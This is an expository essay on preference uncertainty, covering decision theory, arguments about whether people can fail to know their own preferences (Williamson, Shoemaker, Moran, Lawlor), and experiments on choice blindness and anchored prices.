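# Acting on preferences one does not fully know

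## Preferences, utility and the ways of not knowing what one wants

Preference uncertainty is an agent's uncertainty about what she prefers. It differs from uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain or a train will be late, which has a much larger literature. Decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice, describes an agent who compares her options and takes the one she ranks highest. Most decision theorists take for granted that she knows her own ranking. In *Indeterminate preferences*, Peterson says it is commonly assumed that an agent who has a preference knows that she has it, and argues that this assumption is dubious.

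People often seem to lack this knowledge. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, imagines a young woman, Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and is startled to hear in her head the words "have another". She cannot tell whether they are an answer, a question or a passing thought, and when she asks herself whether she wants a second child, no answer comes. Putting away her son's outgrown clothes, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance turns out to be pregnant. None of this settles the matter. Her situation is ordinary, and Schulz (2020), in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, uses her as an example in decision theory, where the question becomes whether she prefers life with a second child to the family as it is.

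### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference relation ranks an agent's options in pairs, recording which one she prefers or that she is indifferent. Decision theorists usually require the ranking to be complete, meaning that it covers every pair, and transitive, meaning that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she also likes C at least as much as A. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her with a sure loss. Suppose she starts with A and would swap it for B, and B for C, yet prefers A to C. She will then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves her with A again and less money.

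A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a more preferred outcome gets a higher number. If the numbers represent only this order, their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two pairs of outcomes, one with utilities 2 and 4 (average 3) and the other with utilities 0 and 5 (average 2.5). Replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes but gives the second pair the higher average.

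This matters because decision theorists need averages as soon as an agent is unsure what her options will lead to. Her credence in a proposition is her degree of confidence in it, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by her credences:

EU(option) = sum, over the possible states of the world, of credence in the state × utility of the option's outcome in that state

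Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, illustrates the rule with someone on the way to an appointment. Walking will make her a little late whatever the traffic (utility −1). The bus will make her very late if traffic is heavy (−2) and early if it is light (1). If her credence in heavy traffic is one half, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is higher than that of walking, so she should take the bus. Walking becomes better once her credence in heavy traffic rises above two thirds.

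But where do numbers like −2 come from? Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that choices reveal only an order. On their view, picking tea over coffee shows that someone likes tea better, but no observation could show that she likes it twice as much. The reply was to look at choices that involve risk. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces this idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, in a simpler form, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

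The Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration uses three holidays. Whatever her doubts about children, Katherine may be clear that she likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. She is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that leads to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam. She will presumably take the ticket if Cardiff is almost sure to come up, and Bangkok if Cardiff has hardly any chance. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. If that probability is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, the ticket has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Since she is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok, Bangkok must also have utility 3/4.

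The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If she had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4, still three quarters of the way up. (Each new number is four times the old one plus one.) Temperature scales work in the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one temperature is "twice as warm" as another depends on the scale, but comparisons between intervals are the same on both. For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to compare two people. Katherine and her partner could share every one of these preferences even if Cardiff would delight her and he would see it as merely the least bad option. A similar problem arises in comparing two utility functions that one person thinks may be her own, which makes it hard for her to average them.

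The method applies the expected-utility rule backwards, from choices to utilities, so it works only for agents who rank gambles in an orderly way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the preferences must be complete and transitive, and must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity roughly means that for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is equally good. Independence means that a component common to two gambles makes no difference to which is better. Any agent who meets these conditions has a utility function, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

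The method fails in the case of a second child because Katherine cannot report the probability at which she is indifferent. An observer could instead offer her gambles and watch which she takes. Schwarz urges caution because someone who is indifferent may pick at random, someone else may misunderstand the offer, and the offer itself changes what the person believes about her situation. He therefore distinguishes an agent's dispositions to choose from her current ranking, which reflects her present beliefs and desires. He argues that the gamble method at best derives utilities from that ranking, which Katherine is unsure of.

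### Two readings of the theory

Theorists disagree about what utilities represent. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew distinguishes two conceptions. On the preference-first reading, only preferences are real attitudes. Saying that a person has certain utilities and credences means only that ranking her options by the resulting expected utilities reproduces her order of preference. She cannot justify a preference by citing her utilities, since she has them only because she has the preference. On the deliberative reading, utilities and credences are real attitudes, which she consults to make a choice and can cite to defend it. In favour of this reading, Pettigrew notes that people ordinarily give reasons when asked why they prefer one thing to another.

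Ignorance of one's own utilities is a problem for the deliberative reading, because an agent cannot multiply a credence by a utility she does not know. In a table like the one for the bus example, Katherine might fill in the row for keeping her family as it is, but she would have to leave the row for having a second child blank. The preference-first reading avoids this problem because none of its conditions requires knowledge, so her preferences could be complete and transitive even if she does not know what they are.

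A theory with that immunity has little to offer someone who is still trying to decide. It also does not rule out ignorance of one's own preferences. As Schulz observes, even if preferences are only patterns of actual and hypothetical choice, a person can be uncertain how she would choose, and therefore uncertain what she prefers.

Marcus argues in *Knowing what you Want* that a desire cannot guide a person's deliberate actions if she is wholly unaware of it. If she had no idea that she wanted ice cream and found herself walking to the freezer, it would seem to her that some force had taken over her body. Merely learning of the desire is not enough either. In one of Marcus's cases, Issa asks her roommate what she wants to eat, and he tells her ice cream, because she is always glad afterwards when she has it and always sorry when she has anything else. She fetches it, but according to Marcus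 she is acting on his advice about what will please her more than on her own desire. A friend could likewise tell Katherine, correctly, that she wants another child, which would be useful evidence for a calculation but might still leave her unmoved.

### Conditions that resemble preference uncertainty

Much of what Katherine does not know has nothing to do with her preferences. She may wonder whether she would conceive, whether the birth would go well and what a second child would cost. This is uncertainty about the world, though it can look like uncertainty about preference. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets does not know which would leave her better off, but she knows she wants the winning one. Schulz means preference uncertainty to include uncertainty about intrinsic preferences, which do not depend on a further aim as the preference for a particular ticket does. A rough test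 is to ask whether Katherine would still be in doubt if she had all the relevant facts. The test is rough because she may be unable to learn some of those facts, such as what life with two children feels like, before she has lived it.

She may also be unsure whether she will have another child. Part of that uncertainty is indecision, which ends when she decides. If her partner refuses, she could know that she will not have one and still not know whether she wants one. Lawlor makes a related distinction between the question of what to want, or which ends to pursue, and the question of what one wants. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because people seldom ask what they want until they have something to decide.

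Incomplete preferences are harder to distinguish from preference uncertainty. They leave some pairs of options unranked, which is different from being indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, on which a sensible person may have no view. If Katherine's preferences are incomplete in this way, she has no ranking of the two futures to discover. The difference is easy to miss in formal models because theorists often represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and models of preference uncertainty also use such sets. If Katherine is uncertain, exactly one function in the set is hers and she has credences about which it is, whereas if her preferences are incomplete, no single function is hers and choice rules cannot rely on one. Ambivalence, which is wanting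 the child and also not wanting it, differs from both. Lawlor notes that people rarely stay ambivalent for long, because someone soon asks which they want more.

An agent can also foresee that her preferences will change. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. He predicts that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He knows what he prefers now and what he will prefer later, and his difficulty is that the two conflict. Katherine would be in his position if she were sure that she does not now want a second child and that she would want it once it arrived.

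Suppose next that Katherine knows she wants another child but keeps putting off the conversation with her partner. This is weakness of will, because she fails to act on a preference she knows she has. The delay would look the same to an onlooker if she did not know what she wanted, and it can mislead her too. Lawlor describes how a person who has done nothing for long enough comes under pressure to explain the inaction, and settles on something like "I wanted it, but not enough". Economists who identify preference with choice have trouble describing weakness of will, since on their definition whatever she does is what she prefers.

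Finally, Katherine might be certain that she wants a second child but unsure whether it would be right to have one, perhaps because of what she owes to the son she already has. Some formal models treat moral uncertainty much like preference uncertainty, with the agent weighing rival moral theories by her credence in each. According to Pettigrew, someone who decides purely by the demands of morality uses a scale of value that is not her own, whereas someone who is unsure of her utilities is still trying to do what is best by her own standards, although she does not know exactly what they are.

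### Three open questions

Schulz argues that a rational agent can be uncertain about her own preferences, as Katherine is, and that this uncertainty should play the same role in decisions as uncertainty about facts in the world. One might object that a preference Katherine cannot identify is not a preference, or that failing to identify it is a lapse of rationality.

If an agent can be uncertain about her own preferences, a natural way to model this, described by Pettigrew, is to treat her utility function as one more unknown feature of the world. "Katherine's utility function ranks a second child higher" becomes a hypothesis like "traffic will be heavy". Katherine can collect evidence about it, assign it a credence, and then choose by averaging over the candidate functions. This approach keeps the expected utility framework, but it requires utilities from different candidate functions to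 be comparable, and measuring utility by gambles does not make them comparable.

The remaining question is whether there is already a fact about what Katherine wants that she could fail to know. She may feel that she really does or does not want another child and that it is important to find out which. Lawlor thinks that in many ordinary cases such a person is right, and that she finds out by inference from what she imagines and how she reacts. The philosophers Lawlor opposes hold that a person normally knows her desires without such inference, and some add that she creates a desire by interpreting herself or by making up her mind. On that last view, until Katherine has done this, there is no fact that could make a 70 per cent credence that she wants a second child right or wrong.

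## Whether a rational agent can fail to know its own preferences

A mental state is luminous if anyone who is in it is always in a position to know that she is. Pain seems luminous, since a person apparently need only attend to her pain to know that she has it. If preferences were luminous too, Katherine could learn whether she wants a second child by giving the question her full attention. If she stayed uncertain, that would mean either that she had not tried hard enough or that she had no preference to find. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that hardly any mental state is luminous. Schulz's *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* adapts his argument to preferences.

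### Williamson's argument from gradual change

Williamson's example is feeling cold, which he thinks is as good a candidate for luminosity as any. Someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she does nothing but attend to how cold she feels, and the change is so slow that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, sets out the argument in five premises, which amount to the following:

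1. Luminosity: whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know that she does.
2. Attention: since she is doing all she can to decide whether she feels cold, she knows it whenever she is in a position to know it.
3. Margin for error: if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. At dawn she feels cold.
5. At noon she does not feel cold.

These claims cannot all be true. She feels cold at dawn, so luminosity and attention imply that she knows she does. The margin for error then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these steps through the morning leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. Williamson rejects luminosity and concludes that, at some point in the morning, she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

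The margin for error is the premise that needs defending. Williamson derives it from the idea that knowledge requires safety from error, meaning that a person does not know something if she could easily have been wrong about it. In one of Berker's examples, someone decides out of pessimism that a lottery ticket will lose. Even if it does, the pessimist did not know that it would, because the balls could easily have bounced differently and the pessimist would still have believed it would lose. According to Williamson, the woman is in a similar position if she is about to stop feeling cold, because she cannot tell her present feeling from the one she will have a millisecond later, when "I feel cold" will be false.

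The argument applies beyond temperature, to any state that can disappear in steps too small to notice. Suppose that when her son is one, Katherine strongly prefers to have a second child, and that by the time he is four, she clearly prefers the family as it is. If her first preference fades too slowly for her to notice a change from one day to the next, then on some day she still prefers to have a second child but does not know it.

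Schulz claims only that at some points in the gradual change it is rational for Katherine to be uncertain of her preference. This is weaker than claiming that she does not know it, because people can arguably know things of which they are less than certain. Katherine may know that her son is at nursery, for example, while allowing some small chance that he has been sent home. The weaker claim is enough for decision theory, because an agent whose credence is divided between two hypotheses about her preferences already faces the question of how to choose.

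### Berker's reply

Berker argues that safety does not support the margin for error. On the most natural reading, safety means that a person knows something only if there is no very similar case in which she believes it falsely. A millisecond after the woman's last moment of knowledge, she may have stopped believing that she feels cold, and then she has no false belief. Williamson could close this gap by assuming that if she believes it at one moment, she also believes it at the next. But applying that assumption repeatedly implies that at noon she still believes she feels cold. The assumption is like the claim that one hair can never make the difference between being bald and not, which sounds plausible but leads to absurdity.

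Williamson himself defends the premise by appealing to degrees of confidence. A millisecond later the woman is almost as confident as before that she feels cold. If she does not feel cold by then, most of that confidence is misplaced, so on his view her earlier confidence was not reliable enough for knowledge.

Berker answers with an example that measures felt cold in an imaginary unit, the "freezon". The woman's feeling falls steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, while her confidence that she feels cold falls at a matching steady rate from 1 to 0. She counts as feeling cold while her feeling is above 30 freezons, and as believing that she feels cold while her confidence is above 0.8. Her confidence reaches 0.8 exactly when her feeling reaches 30, so she stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold. She never has a false belief about whether she feels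 cold, and Berker thinks it would be absurd to call her unreliable.

Many defenders of luminosity hold that feelings and beliefs about them are not fully separate, so that someone who has reflected as well as she can will believe that she feels cold only if she does. Berker does not try to prove this, but he objects that Williamson has to assume it is false, although it is the main point in dispute. Srinivasan, in *Are we luminous?*, defends Williamson's margin for error with an empirical assumption about creatures like us. Roughly, someone who believes that she feels cold could easily have believed the same if she had felt very slightly warmer. If so, someone near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold could always easily have had a false belief, whether or not she actually forms one.

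Schulz's conclusion survives even if Berker is right. At the end of the freezon example, the woman knows that she feels cold but is still uncertain, because her confidence is barely above 0.8. To rule out uncertainty, a critic would have to claim that a rational person's confidence stays at 1 until the feeling stops and then drops immediately to 0. Berker considers this a possible ideal but accepts that human confidence could not jump this way between moments a person can hardly tell apart.

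It is also harder to defend the claim that preferences are luminous than the claim that feelings are. Katherine may prefer to have a second child even while she is asleep or thinking about her tax return, when she feels nothing in particular. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025), a recent reply to Williamson, defends the luminosity of beliefs by proposing that being confident of something is part of what it is to believe it. This does not obviously help with preferences, because wanting a child does not seem to consist in being confident of anything, unless desires are themselves beliefs about what is good.

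The argument from gradual change shows only that Katherine is uncertain on the days when her preference is about to reverse. She is nearly indifferent then, so she has little to lose by choosing wrongly. Schulz cites Keith DeRose's suggestion that concepts may be transparent in their core applications even if they are unclear at their margins. Perhaps, then, Katherine could always recognise a strong preference. If so, the argument would show that preference uncertainty is possible, but not that it matters.

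It becomes important once strength of preference matters. In the example of the three holidays, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok might slowly fall from 0.9 to 0.5 for Katherine. She may be certain throughout that she likes it less than Cardiff and more than Amsterdam. But for any value on the way down, such as 0.7, there is a time when she cannot tell whether Bangkok is above or below it. Misjudging this can lead her to take the wrong gamble even though she has the order right.

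### Shoemaker's argument against self-blindness

In papers published in 1988 and 1994, Sydney Shoemaker argued for a close tie between being rational and knowing one's own mind. He was arguing against the theory that introspection is a kind of inner sense, which detects mental states much as eyes detect objects. If introspection worked like sight, a person could lack it and still be as rational and intelligent as anyone else, just as blind people are. Shoemaker calls such a person "self-blind". She has the concepts of belief and desire, but she can learn about her own only as other people do, for example by watching what she does. Shoemaker argues that nobody could be in this condition.

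Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, reconstruct his main argument, in which a rational man called George is supposedly self-blind about his beliefs:

1. George sees that there is something wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". (Philosophers call this Moore's paradox.)
2. Because he is rational, he avoids such sentences.
3. He also sees that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
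4. If he carries on in this way, nothing in his behaviour will reveal that he lacks ordinary self-knowledge.
5. If George could nevertheless be self-blind, we could not be sure that the rest of humanity is not self-blind too.
6. Since that is absurd, we should conclude that self-blindness is impossible.

Byrne and Paul doubt the later steps. They suggest that Shoemaker may merely have described a good way to fake self-knowledge. Even if George gains real knowledge by this route, he may be relying on a backup for an inner sense that other people have. They compare him to people with red-green colour blindness, who pick up on other cues and use the words "red" and "green" so well that nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Their success does not show that nobody has normal colour vision. In *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003), Amy Kind makes the related objection that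 Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. Parrott argues in *Self blindness and self knowledge* (2017) that even if self-blindness is impossible, a mental state and the person's belief about it may still be entirely distinct.

Shoemaker also argued that rational people revise their attitudes to keep them consistent, and that they cannot do so rationally without knowing what those attitudes are. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a seminar handout, raises the objection that such revision could be automatic. It replies on Shoemaker's behalf that some revision involves deliberate action, such as running an experiment to settle a conflict between two beliefs, which makes sense only for someone who knows about the conflict. Fricke, in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge*, denies that people must know they have a belief to revise it rationally. Applied to preferences, Shoemaker's argument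 would concern someone whose preferences run in a circle, which leaves her open to a money pump. Knowing about the circle would help her remove it, but it doesn't follow that she must already know every preference she has.

Even if Shoemaker's argument succeeds completely, Katherine could still be uncertain about a preference. University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) points out that self-blindness is a complete lack of introspective access to some kind of mental state. Shoemaker accepts that introspection sometimes fails, as when a wounded soldier does not notice his pain until the battle is over. Katherine is not self-blind, because she knows many of her preferences and is unsure of one.

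Shoemaker makes a more direct claim about desire, which Lawlor quotes and disputes. He says that a rational person who wants something will, other things being equal, answer yes to "Shall I give you this?" and therefore also to "Do you want this?" Lawlor imagines someone asking Katherine "Shall I give you another child?" Katherine could not answer just by being rational and understanding the words. She would have to notice what the offer made her imagine and feel, and then interpret it. Shoemaker had earlier written that people can list their beliefs by listing things that are true, but that he knew no equally simple formula for listing their desires.

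The comparison with belief is also weak where it helps George most. "Please close the window, but I don't want you to" is about as odd as the sentence about rain. But in another of MIT's examples, a person calls going for a run highly desirable and adds that she does not want to go, which is a common experience. Katherine could be convinced that a sibling would be good for everyone and still wonder whether she wants one.

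Shoemaker's test shows even less about the strength of a preference than about its existence. "Shall I give you this?" has a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't show how much a person wants the thing. She could ask herself about the gambles used to measure utility, but they would help only if she could answer confidently near the point of indifference, where she is most likely to hesitate. An agent could therefore pass Shoemaker's test for every desire and still not know the utilities she needs to calculate an average.

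### If preferences are choices

Some economists hold that to prefer one option to another is to choose it when both are available. A person normally knows what she chooses, so on this view her preferences cannot be hidden from her.

This works for choices Katherine has already made. But she has never faced most of the choices that decision theory ranks, and nobody will ever offer her most of the gambles used to measure utility. If preferences include how she *would* choose, Schulz's point about hypothetical choices applies, since she may not know what she would say if her partner proposed a second child tonight.

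An economist could insist that only actual choices count as preferences. This removes the uncertainty about what Katherine prefers, but it also means that before she chooses, she would have no preference between the two futures to consult. She would also lack the complete ranking of gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method needs to yield a utility function.

Tying desire to behaviour can even make self-knowledge harder. Baumann explains in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* that Bertrand Russell identified what a person desires with whatever would end a cycle of restless behaviour. Russell concluded that people discover their own motives as they discover other people's, by observing actions and inferring the desire behind them. He thought mistakes were easy to make, because only experience can show what will end the restlessness.

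### Three accounts of how people know their desires

If people do not automatically know all their desires, they need some way to discover them, and the mistakes they can make depend on the method they use.

Alex Byrne proposes that people find out what they want by considering the thing they might want. He compares this to how people know their beliefs. A person can find out whether she believes that it is raining by looking at the weather and going from "It is raining" to "I believe that it is raining". This step is hard to get wrong, since anyone who sincerely reasons from "It is raining" already believes it. For desire, Byrne proposes a similar step from "Having this would be desirable" to "I want this". On this view, Katherine would ask herself how desirable life with a second child is, and would not need to study her own behaviour.

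That step is more fallible. The reluctant runner judges the run desirable but does not want to go, so the rule would lead her to believe she has a desire she lacks. Byrne allows for exceptions of this kind. The rule can also miss desires, as when someone craves a cigarette but sees nothing desirable about smoking it. Katherine could make the first error if she has good reasons for a second child that do not move her, and the second if she longs for one against her better judgement.

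Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), thinks that a rational person normally knows her attitudes by making up her mind. Lawlor illustrates this with the fear of unemployment. Someone who wonders whether she fears losing her job asks whether unemployment is something to be feared and weighs the reasons. In reaching an answer she forms the fear, or forms it afresh, so she does not need to detect it. Katherine would likewise ask whether a second child is to be desired. If she could not say what she wanted, the ordinary explanation would be that she had not yet made up her mind.

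Moran allows that people have desires they cannot avow. A therapist might convince a patient that he wants revenge even though the patient sees no reason to want it. But Moran thinks such knowledge is not ordinary self-knowledge and leaves the person estranged from the desire, as if it belonged to someone else. The same would be true of anything Katherine inferred from her own reactions.

Lawlor objects that this confuses finding out what one wants with deciding what to want. Katherine can set aside whether a second child is affordable, or good for her son, and still ask whether she wants one. She can also discover that she wants something and decide against it. On Moran's account, deliberating would give her a view about what to want, but she may need to know what she already wants before she can form that view sensibly.

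On Lawlor's own account, people often infer a desire as the best explanation of what goes on in their minds. Katherine notices what she keeps imagining, replays the scenes and tries out "I want another child" to see whether it fits. Lawlor describes two signs that it does. The desire would explain why she keeps having these thoughts, and the thoughts change once she acknowledges it. She starts to feel hope or anticipation, and wonders how to go about having another child instead of whether she wants one.

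These signs are not proof. Katherine may notice that the baby she pictures is always just like her son, and realise that she wants to have his infancy over again. Her earlier conclusion would then have been a plain mistake about a desire she really had. People can also go wrong because they dislike not knowing. Some accept the first answer that occurs to them and arrange their lives around it, while others never settle on an answer because a more complicated desire might always explain the same feelings.

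Lawlor's account fits preference uncertainty best, since it treats "I want another child" as a hypothesis for which Katherine can have more or less evidence. It is also the most convincing account of her case, because neither the merits of having a child nor trying to decide seems to settle what she wants. The account is less persuasive for simpler desires, and Lawlor grants that someone with a dry throat may just know that she wants a drink. Byrne's method could produce the same kind of uncertainty, because a person can be unsure how desirable something is and whether her desires follow her judgement. Moran's account allows the least uncertainty, because to the extent that Katherine forms her desire in deciding, any credence she has about it beforehand is more like a prediction of what she will decide.

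### Advice or a standard of assessment

Suppose Katherine does not know what she prefers. She asks a friend what to do, and the friend says "Do whatever you prefer". She cannot use this as advice, but someone who later found out what she had preferred could use it to judge whether she chose well. Similarly, a person who does not know her utilities cannot use the rule of maximising expected utility to make a choice, though the rule remains a standard for assessing the choice she makes.

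Many philosophers want more than that from a theory of rationality. As Berker puts it, rationality seems to involve doing the best one can with what one has, and it sounds strained to call someone irrational because of something she could not detect even on reflection. This is a reason to look for a rule that uses Katherine's credences about her preferences instead of the preferences themselves. Schulz proposes such a rule, in which Katherine averages over the utility functions that may be hers.

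Credences can change gradually too. If Katherine's credence that she wants a second child slowly falls below 0.6, then by Williamson's reasoning there will be a day when it is still above 0.6 but she is not in a position to know that it is. 3:16 AM's *Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* concludes more generally that appeals to probability or expected value do not restore the transparency that luminosity would provide. Williamson thinks that no plausible standard of rationality has demands that people can always recognise. Berker finds it plausible, at least for those who share the intuition about doing one's best, that a person who has inquired as far as possible cannot be wrong about what it is rational to believe. But Katherine has to decide long before she has inquired that far.

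A rule can therefore count as advice even if people do not always know its inputs. "Bake until golden" is useful to a cook even though she sometimes can't tell whether the bread is golden yet. A reasonable test is whether a person can usually apply the rule accurately enough to do better than she would without it. By that test, "choose what you prefer" is good advice about ice cream for most people but poor advice for Katherine about having a second child. A rule based on her credences could still help her if she has a fair idea of how confident she is, even if she can't say whether her credence is 0.6 or 0.65.

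In some cases, people may not need to know the inputs either. A thirsty person can go from wanting water to fetching it without ever thinking "I want water". John Broome has discussed whether people can reason *with* their preferences in this way, rather than *about* them. If they can, a preference that was active in someone's thinking could guide her even if she had no belief about whether she had it. Schulz mentions this as an alternative to his own view but doubts that it can handle degrees of uncertainty. A preference that is active in Katherine's reasoning would push her towards one option, and it is unclear how it could also reflect that she is only 60 per cent confident of having it.

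## What experiments show about people's knowledge of their preferences

Philosophical arguments can show that a rational person may be uncertain of her preferences, but not how often people are. To find out, psychologists and economists ask people to choose between things, price them and explain their choices, and then check whether the answers are consistent. They often are not. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other.

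Such results may come from misreporting, where a person has a stable preference but states it wrongly, or from noise, where she applies it imprecisely and her answers vary. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no preference ready and construct one when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. A request for a price draws attention to amounts of money, so the large prize counts for more.

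If Katherine misreports her preference or applies it noisily, she has a preference she could be uncertain about. But if she would construct one only when asked, then until she is asked there is no preference for her credences to be right or wrong about.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants objected at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who later said they had noticed something raises the figure to 26 per cent at most. Participants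 were no more likely to notice the swap when the two faces were less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, although the woman in the photograph they were holding was not smiling.

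Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, asked 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket to taste two jams and smell two teas. For each product, the shoppers named their favourite, tried it again and explained their choice. For either the jam or the tea, the experimenters used divided jars with a lid at each end and secretly turned them over before the last sample, so that shoppers got the one they had not chosen. About 14 per cent of the shoppers noticed immediately. About a third noticed if the count includes those who spoke up later or said only that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, fewer than half noticed by this broader count.

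The shoppers did not seem to find the samples hard to tell apart. They rated how easy it was on a ten-point scale, and the average ratings were 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Half of the shoppers expected to take home the product they chose as a reward, but they detected no more switches of jam than the others did, and fewer switches of tea (20 per cent against 46 per cent).

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether people in such experiments fail to notice the switch. The researchers had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which switched eight of their choices. The participants objected to 56 per cent of the switches. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs. They identified 83 per cent of the switches they had let pass, and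 rarely picked a pair that the computer had not switched. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at switches they did not mention. Some had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the false result was part of the experiment.

In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces, and later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they had not reported. But this is a poor measure of what they had noticed, because they also identified only about half of the switches they had complained about aloud. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the switches they did not report. The figure may be different for experiments with card tricks and jam jars, where people can't attribute a switch to pressing the wrong key, though they may also be reluctant to accuse an experimenter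 in person.

Even someone who misses a switch may have a stable preference. She may prefer one face to another but forget which of the two strangers she pointed to. If she is nearly indifferent, she also has little reason to protest, and participants in the 2025 experiments did object more often when they were confident of their choice. The experiments are better evidence about the reasons people give. Of the ten people who never objected in the colour photograph experiment, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone prefers what she is defending.

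### Looking for reasons before choosing

If people can produce reasons so easily, searching for reasons might lead them to choose badly. Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). They let students choose one of five posters to take home. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and van Gogh, and three were humorous. Before choosing, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about something unrelated. About 36 per cent of those who gave reasons chose a humorous poster, compared with 5 per cent of the others. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were on average less satisfied with their posters.

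Wilson argues that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most. It is easier to say what is funny about a picture than why a painting is pleasant to live with. The reasons change a person's attitude for a while, and then her earlier liking returns. This supports the view that people misreport their preferences, because the students seem to have had fairly stable tastes that the exercise hid from them. Both groups may instead have constructed their preferences on the spot, but then it is less clear why preferences constructed without reasons should last better.

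The study was small, and choosing a free poster is a minor decision. Satisfaction weeks later is also an imperfect guide to what someone preferred when she chose. Still, the result raises a difficulty for Moran's view that a person normally learns what she wants by considering what there is reason to want. If Katherine lists the advantages of a second child, the list may reflect what she can easily describe.

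### Prices based on an arbitrary number

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from people setting prices after considering a meaningless number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount, called an anchor, equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, under rules that gave them a chance of really buying a product and an incentive to answer honestly. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest numbers offered an average of $16.

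The students may not have known what a keyboard was like to use, so the researchers turned to an unpleasant noise, which they played to people before asking how much money they would want to hear it again. In one experiment, 132 people heard a 30-second sample. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents then demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents and 44 cents for those asked about neither amount. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds, although everyone was growing familiar with the noise.

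Higher stakes did not remove the effect. When 90 students set prices for listening to noises ten times as long, those with social security numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average and the rest asked for $3.55. In another experiment, 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen. Bidding brought prices within each group closer together, but groups with different arbitrary anchors still ended up with different prices.

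The researchers also tested whether people were treating the anchor as useful information. They gave 44 students three anchors in turn, each with a different noise. Some students saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the rest saw the same amounts in reverse. The first anchor had the most influence, though the order should not have mattered if the anchors were simply information. For the last noise, students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, although their most recent anchors would have pushed them the other way.

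Later researchers have often found weaker effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the product experiment in a laboratory with students in Los Angeles. When 78 of them stated what they would pay, the correlations between anchors and prices were all close to zero. For a cordless keyboard, the students with the highest anchors offered $28 and those with the lowest offered $31. In a similar experiment with selling prices, only one product out of six showed a significant effect, and an experiment with lotteries showed none. The products were not identical to the originals, and the researchers accept that moving from a classroom to a laboratory may have mattered.

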